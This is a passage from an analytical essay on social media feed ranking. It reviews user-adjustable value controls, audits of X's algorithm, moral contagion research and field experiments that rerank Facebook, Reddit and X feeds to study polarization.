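It is unclear how many people would use such controls. The researchers paid their participants, and those in the second study of the 19-value feed had to move at least one slider before they could continue. Stray's announcement gives the number of MySky users but not how many have changed a setting. Kim's participants complained that existing controls are hard to find. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, call usability a major barrier to adoption and put their own controls directly into a Bluesky feed. Their user study suggests that this increases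 people's sense of agency, which is encouraging, but people who feel in control during a study may still lose interest in the settings over a year.

The default sets the moral standard for everyone who leaves the settings alone. In the 19-value system, if all the sliders stay at 0, every post scores 0 and the rule for ties restores X's order. Trattner points out that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

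The platform also makes many of the choices itself, since both browser extensions reorder only posts that X has already selected. A secular user in the second country could give tolerance and independent thought the highest possible weights and still not see the cartoon if X had not selected it. MySky does better because it also opens up the selection of candidate posts. Extensions are also mostly limited to web browsers, because the large platforms' mobile apps generally don't let outsiders alter the feed.

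Lazar's objection that ranking has collective effects that no user can choose applies here too. Suppose 60% of users in a country set tolerance and equality to −1. A minority's posts about its mistreatment would lose much of their audience, although no government or company had demoted them. Each user would have made a legitimate choice about their own feed, and the minority would have no one to appeal to.

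Kolluri and colleagues have a related worry, that people will promote only the values of their own political side and stop seeing anything else. Kim's results are somewhat reassuring, because the feeds that participants designed were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed. But the participants designed them for an imaginary person, from a balanced set of posts, while a researcher listened.

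Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down, based on the range found across the population. A user might, for example, be able to reduce tolerance only to the level in the least tolerant tenth of feeds. This would stop people from removing a value completely. But somebody would have to pick the limit and decide whether the relevant population is a country or the world, and individual choice was supposed to avoid such questions.

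Individual choice is a good way to decide what a feed should show first when the user has a view about it and the choice mainly affects that user. This covers a lot of ordinary use, including jokes, gardening and how much news to read before bed. It doesn't settle what the default should be, how to define the terms on the sliders or how to treat minorities.

The same technology would also work without the user's consent. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that a company or a state could set the weights for everyone. A government could set the weights for tradition and obeying rules to 1 and the weight for independent thought to −1 in every personal feed in the country. Editors can fill by hand the prominent places where China's rules require mainstream values to be promoted, but a language model that rates every post would make it much easier to extend that duty to each user's own feed.

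The team proposes two protections. Outsiders could use the same classifier to detect which values a feed promotes, and users could reorder their feeds privately on their own devices. Detection is useful wherever researchers can collect posts and publish what they find. Reordering is a weaker protection, because a government that imposes a ranking can also ban the software that undoes it, and the software can reorder only the posts the platform sends.

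## What deployed feeds amplify and how speakers adapt

Scoring the posts in a feed shows which values the feed contains, but not why those posts appear. A woman's X feed could be full of furious posts about immigration because she follows angry people, because she enjoys angry posts no matter who writes them, or because the ranking algorithm picks the angriest posts from a pool that is calmer overall.

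To tell them apart, researchers audit a working feed by comparing its posts with a baseline. On X, the baseline is usually the chronological feed of accounts the user follows. If the ranked feed is angrier, the user's choice of accounts can't fully explain the anger. Her taste still might, because she may prefer the angrier posts from those accounts, and researchers have to ask her to find out.

Studies later found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links on other sites, though many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations drew them there. Media Bias Detector's *Examining Media Coverage of Misinformation* cites research in which only 0.4% of recommendations led to extremist channels.

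### Ranked tweets against chronological ones

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known audit of this kind. The team recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

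Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also said whether its author expressed hostility towards the other side. The table shows the difference between the engagement and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings normally vary.

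| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger the authors expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Anger the readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the readers felt | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting more tweets like these, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting more tweets like these, political tweets | −0.18 |

In an earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, 62% of political tweets in the engagement feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%. Most of the anger was therefore already present in tweets from accounts people had chosen to follow, and the algorithm added to it.

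The last two rows of the table show how participants rated the algorithm's selection against the newest tweets. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices for tweets in general, but liked its political tweets less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed makes people spend more time on the site. For politics, the feed was favoring what held people's attention rather than what they said they wanted.

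Twitter's ranked feed included tweets from accounts the reader didn't follow, which the chronological feed mostly left out, so some of the difference between the feeds may come from the source of the tweets rather than their ranking. This may also explain why the ranked feed was not an echo chamber. Tweets from the reader's own side rose from 48% of political tweets in the chronological feed to 50% in the ranked feed, while tweets from the other side rose from 11% to 16%.

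### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

The hostility fell because people mostly removed tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked their own, which weakens the case for letting users set the standard. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, so a liberal's feed would lose the insults against liberals and keep the ones against conservatives. The new feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side.

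When two tweets had the same score, the team put the one without hostility first instead of choosing at random. The resulting feed contained much less hostility and didn't shift towards the reader's own side. But the participants hadn't asked for this rule; the researchers added their own moral standard where users had no preference.

The results may also depend on which division matters in a country. Milli and colleagues contrast their findings with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's groups by race or religion. In that study, engagement ranking showed people more of their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. Asking users what they want might therefore show them more of other groups in a country divided by religion, but less in one divided by party. Two studies are not enough to establish that. Milli's team also had only about twenty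 tweets per person to choose from, and people might welcome polite posts from opponents if the pool contained more of them.

### Whose values X amplifies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of strangers' posts by studying only posts from accounts that its 715 American participants followed. It examines which of these posts X promoted into the "For You" feed. Participants answered a survey about Schwartz's 19 values, and a language model rated the posts for the same values.

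Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30 between how people ranked the values and how often the posts expressed them. For posts that X promoted, the correlation was −0.15, which means that X tended slightly to promote the values a person ranked lower. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

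The study also helps explain why Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found so much pleasure and novelty in people's X feeds. Epstein and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted openness to change, the group of values that includes novelty, but promoted conservation about four times as strongly. It amplified obeying rules, the security of society and tradition the most, and reduced the presence of caring and dependability. X feeds therefore seem to be full of jokes and surprises largely because people post them, rather than because of the ranking. The team collected the feeds in September and October 2024, just before a presidential election, so the pattern could be different in a quieter month.

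The team's explanation is that people share what they agree with and reply to what annoys them. Participants' likes and reposts matched their values, but Democrats' replies went slightly against theirs. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like; in August 2026 the ratio was 10 to 1. A Democrat who argues with a conservative post may therefore see more conservative posts.

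The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Epstein and colleagues analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and report that replies make up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. They say the mechanism still needs to be tested causally. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports the study as finding that users engage more with content they disagree with. This overstates the result, because likes and reposts showed the opposite pattern.

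Other audits of X found the same main pattern. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that the algorithm favoured emotional and toxic tweets over other tweets from accounts people followed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used AI agents to compare the same two feeds and found more toxic, polarizing and political content in the ranked feed. Right-leaning content was over 22% more common there for left-leaning users, while left-leaning content was 17% less common for right-leaning users.

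Left-leaning users on X get extra right-leaning posts, which should not happen if the feed were only following each user's politics. This tilt doesn't prove that anyone at X chose it. Left-leaning users may reply to those posts, or the posts may be popular across the platform, which raises the engagement the algorithm predicts from everyone. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), researchers had found a similar tilt on Twitter before the company published its code in March 2023.

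### Moral contagion

Some kinds of language spread well on social media however feeds are ranked. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), William Brady and colleagues studied 563,312 messages about three divisive political issues and counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "fight" and "war" (Hendrix, 2021, *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*). Each such word in a message was associated with about 20% more shares, an effect the team called moral contagion.

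The first estimate was somewhat too high. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, repeated the study with 849,266 messages and found an increase of 15% per word. They then combined 27 studies by five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated the increase at 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 19%. The increases multiply, so a post with three such words should get about 140 shares if a similar post with none gets 100.

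The link between moral words and sharing doesn't prove that algorithms promote outrage, though people often cite it as proof. The number of shares depends on both how many people saw a post and how many of them wanted to pass it on, and the studies mostly can't separate the two. Moral words may also be more common in posts about events that people would have shared anyway. Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel (2020), in *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, attribute the effect to people's motives and attention as well as to platform design. Rathje and Van Bavel (2025), in *The Psychology of Virality*, conclude that similar information also spreads offline, where no algorithm ranks it. They add that people often don't like what they widely share, which is another reason not to treat a share as approval.

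Moral contagion implies that an engagement feed can promote outrage even if no one designed it to. If a post has a 1% chance of being shared, a share is worth 30 points, and one moral-emotional word raises that chance to 1.12%, the word adds 0.036 points to the post's expected score. This small gain decides the order of two posts that would otherwise tie, and Narayanan's simulation suggests that small differences can grow as a post spreads from person to person.

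The effect also varies by subject, at least in China. Li, Wang and Cao (2025), in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, analysed 189,872 Weibo posts about 105 events and measured how reposts changed with each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters.

| Subject | Change in reposts |
|---|---|
| Misconduct by police and other local officials | +34% |
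| Education policy | +4% |
| Gender-based violence | −16% |

Even within the last subject, words expressing fear were associated with 31% more reposts. A platform that applied a single worldwide penalty to moral-emotional language to cancel an unfair advantage would also penalize some posts that had no advantage.

### How ranking changes what people say

An audit takes the supply of posts as given, but the people who write posts can see which ones succeed. Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages, shows people which ones spread, and gradually changes what is available to read. A feed could therefore do serious damage even if experiments lasting a few months found little change in readers' beliefs. His article, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, is a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* and offers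 more argument than new data.

The best-known evidence comes from leaked documents about Facebook's 2018 change, which made comments count for much more than likes. Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal report from April 2019 in which company researchers passed on complaints from European political parties. The parties felt that the change had forced them to be more negative and this was leading them towards more extreme policies. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

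These estimates come from the parties themselves, which have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own behavior, and politics in Poland and Spain was also bitter for other reasons. But parties rarely volunteer that they have become nastier, and the researchers were writing for colleagues who had little wish to hear it. It would be fairly surprising if such a direct incentive had no effect.

The supply effect makes audits harder to interpret. In a hypothetical example, an auditor measures the share of negative posts before and after the parties adapt.

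| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the parties adapt | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| After the parties adapt | 80% | 88% | 8 points |

The ranked feed has become worse, but the audit measures a smaller effect because the chronological baseline has become worse too. A user who switches to the chronological feed still gets 80% negative posts. Giving users that choice, as Australia plans to, would improve what the parties post only if enough users switched for the parties to notice.

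Munger argues in the newsletter *Never Met a Science* that the audience's feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. If so, changing the ranking weights may do less than Clementson hopes, because a politician can learn from the likes and comments under a post however the platform ranks it. The weights still affect how many people give that feedback.

The same process could work in favour of a better standard. Stray and colleagues expect that the bridging feeds in their Prosocial Ranking Challenge would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them, partly because creators would have different incentives. Their experiment couldn't test this because it changed what only several thousand people saw, too few for most creators to notice a difference in how their posts performed.

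### Performed virtue and suppressed anger

If a platform rewards respect, people will learn to look respectful. A politician who used to write "my opponent is a liar" may instead write that she has the greatest respect for her opponent and only wishes he would try honesty. A classifier may well score the second version as more respectful, even though it makes the same accusation. Facebook's experience suggests that speakers adapt to what a company measures, even when the company says it values something else.

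Some performance is harmless or even useful. Most courtesy is partly an act, and a reader may prefer an insincere compliment to a sincere insult. Performance becomes a problem when it replaces the behavior the platform wanted to encourage, or when it hides a politician's real views from voters.

There is little direct evidence on whether an explicit standard has this effect. The closest comes from experiments by Brady and Van Bavel (2025), where people who shared moral-emotional messages seemed to others more committed to their own political side, but also less open-minded and less worth talking to across the divide. So people already have reasons to display their virtue, mainly to their allies, and bridging-based ranking might only change which audience they display it to.

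An explicit standard can also penalize anger that people are right to feel. One of the feeds that Stray and colleagues tested subtracts points for moral outrage, insults, and attacks on people's identity. A mother who writes that the police beat her son, and that it is a disgrace nobody has lost their job, is expressing moral outrage even if her account is true. She could write more calmly, but readers would then learn less about how serious the matter is, and the people with the most to complain about would have to rewrite the most.

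Weibo may show where this could lead, since Chinese platforms already have a duty to promote "positive energy". Posts there about an official's misconduct got many more reposts when they used moral-emotional language, but posts about education policy got hardly any more. Li and colleagues think moderation may be part of the reason, because criticism of a whole system is more likely to unite people against it. Users who learned from this would criticize individual officials rather than policies, but the study counted reposts and didn't examine whether anyone changed what they wrote.

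A narrower definition would reduce the risk. In Milli's audit, 62% of the political tweets in the engagement feed expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, so at least 16% expressed anger without that hostility. Penalizing hostility instead of anger could avoid demoting those tweets.

### What auditors can't see

Milli and colleagues captured each person's feed at most four times in just over two weeks, and Epstein and colleagues followed engagement for 24 hours. Both studies were too short to observe speakers adapting, which may take months. Both also covered only Americans and relied on browser extensions, which miss what people see in the mobile app. Milli's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. These results can't show what X promotes in Lagos or Jakarta, where the accounts, the arguments and the classifier's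 mistakes would all be different.

AI agents could make it cheaper to run audits in more countries by replacing volunteers. But without volunteers, an audit can't ask people whether they wanted to see a post, which is the question that made Milli's audit so informative.

Outsiders also depend on the companies for data. Milli's team got the chronological tweets through Twitter's official data service. The European Commission has since fined X for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Working with a company brings other problems. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its feed after the 2020 election, during a major study of that feed. The published study didn't account for these changes, so readers could easily have mistaken the emergency feed for the ordinary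 one.

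## Field experiments that change the ranking and measure the effect

An audit can show that X's ranked feed is more hostile than its chronological one, but not how that hostility affects readers. People with angry feeds may already have been angry, so to isolate the feed's effect, researchers have to change the feed and see whether its readers change too.

These experiments randomly assign each volunteer to either a new feed or the old one. With enough volunteers, the two groups start out much alike in politics, age, temper and other traits, including those nobody thought to measure. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the feed is the likely cause.

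For a long time only the platforms could run such experiments, because only they could alter the ranking. Researchers can now alter it themselves with a browser extension. When a volunteer opens X on a computer, the extension intercepts the posts the platform has sent, passes their text to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order a second or more later. In the best designs, the extension also passes the control group's posts through the server but displays them in their original order, so both groups wait equally long. The extension cannot reorder posts in phone apps.

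Most of these experiments measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

### One value, made explicit

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) took a scale that political scientists use to measure people's anti-democratic attitudes and applied it to posts. The scale covers eight attitudes: dislike of the other party's supporters, willingness to break democratic rules to help one's own side, approval of violence against opponents, readiness to vote for candidates who break democratic rules, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, unwillingness to mix with the other side, and biased judgement of political facts. Two of the researchers graded 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to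 3 on each attitude, so a post could score between 8 and 24. Their ranking put the highest-scoring posts last.

They then recruited 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans. Most read 60 of the posts on a mock website, which took about seven minutes, and then rated the other party. The feeds differed only in how the researchers chose, ordered or covered the posts, and one group saw no feed. The table shows how much less people disliked the other party than those who read the feed ranked by engagement.

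| What people saw | Dislike of the other party, compared with the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 points |
| Hostile posts at the bottom | −5.0 |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Hostile posts replaced with pro-democratic ones | −4.5 |
| Hostile posts blurred behind a warning | −3.2 (could be chance) |
| Equal numbers of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 (could be chance) |

Ranking by the explicit standard worked better than ranking by engagement, and people spent about as long on the feed. But a chronological feed did just as well, so the experiment is better evidence against putting the most popular political posts first than for this scale.

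The warnings made people much more likely to feel that the site threatened free speech, even though they could read any blurred post by clicking on it. Downranking didn't raise this concern, presumably because readers couldn't see it happening. A company that wants to avoid complaints therefore has a reason to prefer downranking.

"Democratic values" is also too broad a name for a ranking that mostly demoted hostility. Support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election defeat, did not change under any feed. Hardly any posts promoted such practices. In a sample of 200 posts, the researchers had given 99% the lowest grade on this measure. The ranking did work without human graders. GPT-4's total scores matched the researchers' fairly well, and in a second experiment with 558 people, a feed ranked by GPT-4 reduced dislike by about as much as the hand-graded one.

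*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) studied posts expressing the same eight attitudes in real feeds. It followed 1,256 American partisans on X for ten days in the summer of 2024, using a browser extension that could change their feeds. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. After that, a language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. These posts made up about a tenth of people's feeds. For one group, the extension moved them so far down the feed that people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. For another, it added about 11 such posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds.

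People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 points. People who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but a survey the day after the experiment found no lasting difference in their emotions.

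Piccardi and colleagues point out that Americans took about three years to cool towards each other by this much. The comparison gives a sense of the effect's size, but it doesn't mean that a week of reranking undid three years of change. The researchers don't know whether the effect lasted a month.

There was no significant change in visits, likes or reposts. People liked 4.96% of posts in the control group and 4.15% in the group with fewer hostile posts. That drop of about a sixth may well be due to chance in a study this small, but it might still worry a product manager, since companies have rejected changes over much smaller losses.

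About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. This helps the experiment, because people who guess its purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want. But it raises a concern for policy, because the two halves of the study show that whoever controls a feed can make people like or dislike a political party a little more without most of them noticing. Existing feeds may already be doing this, and that is as much a reason for disclosure as for a new ranking.

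### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was much larger and longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers. Their analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. Two sevenths of the volunteers were in the control group, and one seventh were assigned to each of five new ranking algorithms, or "rankers". These rankers mostly raised or added good posts, whereas Piccardi's team changed the position of bad ones. The definition of good differed for each ranker.

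| Ranker | What it favours | Change in polarization | Change in reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Posts and comments that show traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same, with points off for insults, attacks on identity, moral outrage and alienation | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Political posts that defy what people expect of liberals or conservatives | −0.020 | −0.064* |
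| Diverse Approval | Political posts likely to interest both an average Republican and an average Democrat | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | News from 95 reliable outlets with a balance of political leanings | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

(The changes are in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the ranker had no effect.)

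Many of the moral choices were in details that the names don't reveal. Challenging Stereotypes looked for posts such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California, or one about a prominent conservative backing a Democrat. It also filtered out posts that a language model rated as too pessimistic or too partisan, so it could exclude a gloomy but accurate post about the climate. Add News took a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. This split reflects an assumption that the centre deserves as much space as both sides combined.

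Diverse Approval has a similar aim to Community Notes, but it used predicted ratings instead of ratings from actual Republicans and Democrats. GPT-4o-mini predicted how an average member of each party would rate a post from 1 to 5, and the post needed at least a 3 from both. The team did not systematically check these predictions. It did drop one of the bridging traits, "nuance", after finding that the classifier mostly gave higher scores to longer comments.

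Nobody asked the users which values their feeds should serve. The core research team chose the first two rankers, which use classifiers from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. Jigsaw also helped pay for testing them. A panel of academics, several of whom also wrote the paper, chose the other three through an open competition, judging entries on scientific interest and on whether they would work in the experiment. This is a sensible way to choose what to test on participants who have agreed to take part, but it would be a poor way to choose the standard for a whole platform.

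### What the five rankers changed

Together the rankers reduced the team's index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, people rated their own side an average of about 40 points higher than the other, and the rankers narrowed this gap by about 1.5 points. This result is less certain than the one for the whole index because it is significant only at the 10% level.

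About half of the change seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, although neither half is statistically significant by itself. Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-point effect as similar to the 2.1-point effect in the earlier experiment on X, but that experiment's figure measures only warmth towards the other party. On that measure, the Challenge's effect was probably well under 1.5 points.

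The result could be due to chance. The team registered ten main outcomes in advance, and if the rankers had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed the 5% significance test. All five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, which is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be because the team compared them all with the same control group. I think the reduction is probably real but very small. The team can't say which ranker works best, since the differences between them could also be due to chance.

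Well-being, empathy for the other side, news knowledge and support for partisan violence did not change detectably. Even people who got extra news were no better at telling real headlines from altered ones. But general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Users reported a slightly worse experience. The team asked whether they had recently learned something useful on each platform, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or that they thought was bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. The team suggests that news can be depressing and that people may not enjoy posts that contradict their expectations. Both rankers also inserted posts from accounts that users didn't follow. A different design might avoid the decline, but Add News shows that a feed can reduce hostility between parties and still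 be less pleasant to use.

In the paper's headline figures, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These figures call for some caution because the paper presents them as results for all five rankers, but its supplement lists nearly the same numbers for the two bridging rankers alone. A simple average of the five separate results gives smaller changes of about −0.29, −0.12 and +0.13 minutes respectively. Diverse Approval even reduced time on X, by half a minute a day.

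These numbers are small, but people spent little time on the altered feeds, about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and less than two on Reddit. A third of a minute is therefore around a tenth of the usual time on X. The safest conclusion is that X can make its feed less hostile without losing its audience. Nobody knows why Facebook and Reddit showed the opposite pattern.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram studies

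Earlier and larger experiments had found no detectable effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, Meta and a group of outside academics changed the feeds of consenting users for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some of them chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less incivility. The chronological feeds did not detectably change their polarization, their political knowledge or the other main attitudes in the study.

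Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular theory that people become extreme because they hear only from their own side. Facebook cut posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, this had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization. The replacement posts came mostly from sources without a strong leaning, not from the other side. In a third experiment, Facebook removed all reshared posts. People saw less news from untrustworthy sources and less political news of any kind, but became no less polarized. They also showed signs of knowing less about current events.

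Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project as its official rapporteur, judged the studies rigorous and ethical but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence. A company can affect what researchers learn by influencing which rankings they test, even if it doesn't interfere with the results. The three experiments changed the order of posts, their sources and whether friends could pass them on, but none specifically targeted hostile posts.

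Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the findings showed the limits of changing people's feeds to depolarize them. That was reasonable at the time, but looks too broad after the experiments on X and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. He wasn't far wrong, though, because the later effects are small.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

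The Meta studies removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and some of them were assigned the ranked one.

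| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

(The figures are differences in percentage points from people who stayed on their original feed. None of those in the last column is significant.)

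Switching X's ranking algorithm on moved opinions to the right, and switching it off did not move them back. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many from news outlets. Some people who saw conservative activists in the ranked feed began to follow them. This seems to explain why the shift lasted, since those activists' posts would still appear after a return to the chronological feed.

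This could explain part of the Meta result. A Facebook user who moves to a chronological feed still sees the pages that years of ranking led her to follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who leave a platform stop seeing those accounts too. They also note that a 2020 experiment in which people deactivated Facebook appeared to reduce support for Trump, although the effect missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

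The asymmetry is not quite proof, because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from the rest. For example, they were older, better educated and followed the news more. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but people who turn an algorithm off may also react to it differently in ways that no survey records. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed.

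Affective polarization did not change in either direction. A study that measured only polarization would have made X's algorithm look politically harmless, even though it changed people's opinions about a war.

### Why the results differ

The experiments' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. The Meta studies could detect changes of about 0.03 standard deviations or more, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a change of 0.027. The Meta studies could easily have missed an effect of that size on Facebook in 2020.

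The rankings also differed. A chronological feed shows whatever people post, and on Facebook it had more political content and less incivility. Piccardi's extension removed hostile political posts and left the others alone. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives this as the most likely reason the results differed from Meta's, and I find that convincing. The explanation also fits the mock website result, where balancing liberal and conservative posts had almost no effect.

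The experiments also differed in how much political content people saw. Everyone on the mock website read only politics and answered questions immediately afterwards. The people in the ten-day experiment were partisans whose feeds contained plenty of politics. Politics is a small part of what most people see on Facebook, so even a large change to it may amount to a few posts a day. Facebook's emergency changes after the 2020 election may have further reduced the difference between the altered and ordinary feeds by making the ordinary feed less inflammatory.

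### Whether a feed should reduce polarization

Trials like these can measure what a standard does. For example, they suggest that Add News slightly reduces hostility but also slightly reduces enjoyment. They can't settle whether that trade-off is worth making, or whether hostility between parties is the right thing to reduce. Similarly, a conservative might welcome the shift in opinion found in the study of X as a correction to biased news coverage, and the study's data couldn't be used to refute that view.

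Stray and colleagues accept that conflict is a basic feature of democracy and say they want to make it constructive rather than eliminate it. They cite agonistic theory, which treats political conflict as permanent, to support this aim. They target the kind of conflict in which people trust only their own side and treat the other as an enemy. They argue that this makes compromise harder, weakens support for democratic norms and can lead to violence.

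The weak point is the link between disliking opponents and behaving undemocratically. The team acknowledges that other scholars have found little evidence for it. The Challenge's rankers reduced dislike without reducing support for violence, and on the mock website dislike fell while support for undemocratic practices did not change. That support was already low, at about 16 on a 100-point scale, so it had little room to fall. Still, these trials haven't yet shown that reducing polarization protects democracy, which matters if that is the main reason for reducing it.

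A deeper objection is that anger can serve justice. In 1963 Martin Luther King complained about white moderates who cared more about avoiding tension than about ending segregation. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be the right response to injustice even when it does the angry person no good. Suppose a gay man rates a party that wants to annul his marriage 10 out of 100, then 20 after six months of a gentler feed. By the experiment's measure, this is progress. He might reasonably say that the party hasn't improved and that he has only become less alert to what it intends.

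The ranking scale has the same problem. A post might say, "They closed the polling station in our neighbourhood. I will never trust anyone who voted for them, I won't have them in my house, and our side should stop making deals with them." It expresses four of the eight attitudes (dislike, distrust, social distance and opposition to bipartisanship), which is enough for Piccardi's extension to push it far down the feed, even if the closure was real and intended to stop people voting.

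Defenders can answer this well, up to a point. People who persecute minorities are usually angry too, and often just as sure that they are in the right. A rule that spared only justified anger would require someone to decide which anger is justified, and few people would trust Meta or X to do that. Most partisan insults are also not part of any struggle against oppression. Even Chantal Mouffe, the best-known agonistic theorist, wants opponents to treat one another as adversaries to defeat, not enemies to destroy.

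Thermometer ratings can't distinguish an adversary from an enemy, because a person may give either one a 10. It would be better to ask people whether they would accept losing an election to the other side, let its supporters speak, or work with them on a local problem. A feed that left people just as angry but more willing to do these things would be a success by Mouffe's standard, even though the thermometer ratings would show no improvement.

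The results also suggest a way to avoid part of the dispute. Add News did not penalize outrage, yet it reduced polarization about as much as the ranker that did. A platform that wants less hostility may not have to penalize anger. It would instead have to decide which outlets count as reliable and balanced. That decision is also contentious, but outsiders can read and challenge a list of 95 outlets.

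### Other countries and whole platforms

All of these experiments took place in the United States, and most of their measures are designed for a two-party system, where every respondent's "other side" is obvious. A team working in Kenya or India would first have to decide whether to ask about parties, religions, ethnic groups or castes, and each choice could favour a different ranker. Add News would be hard to copy in a country where the government controls the main outlets, and researchers would have to check the classifiers in every language.

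American results may not carry over to other countries. In 2021 Nejla Asimovic and colleagues reported on an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which some people left Facebook during a week of genocide remembrance. Those who left ended up thinking less well of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, perhaps because many had little contact with those groups offline. The experiment did not test a ranking, but it shows that Facebook can have a different effect where the divisions are different.

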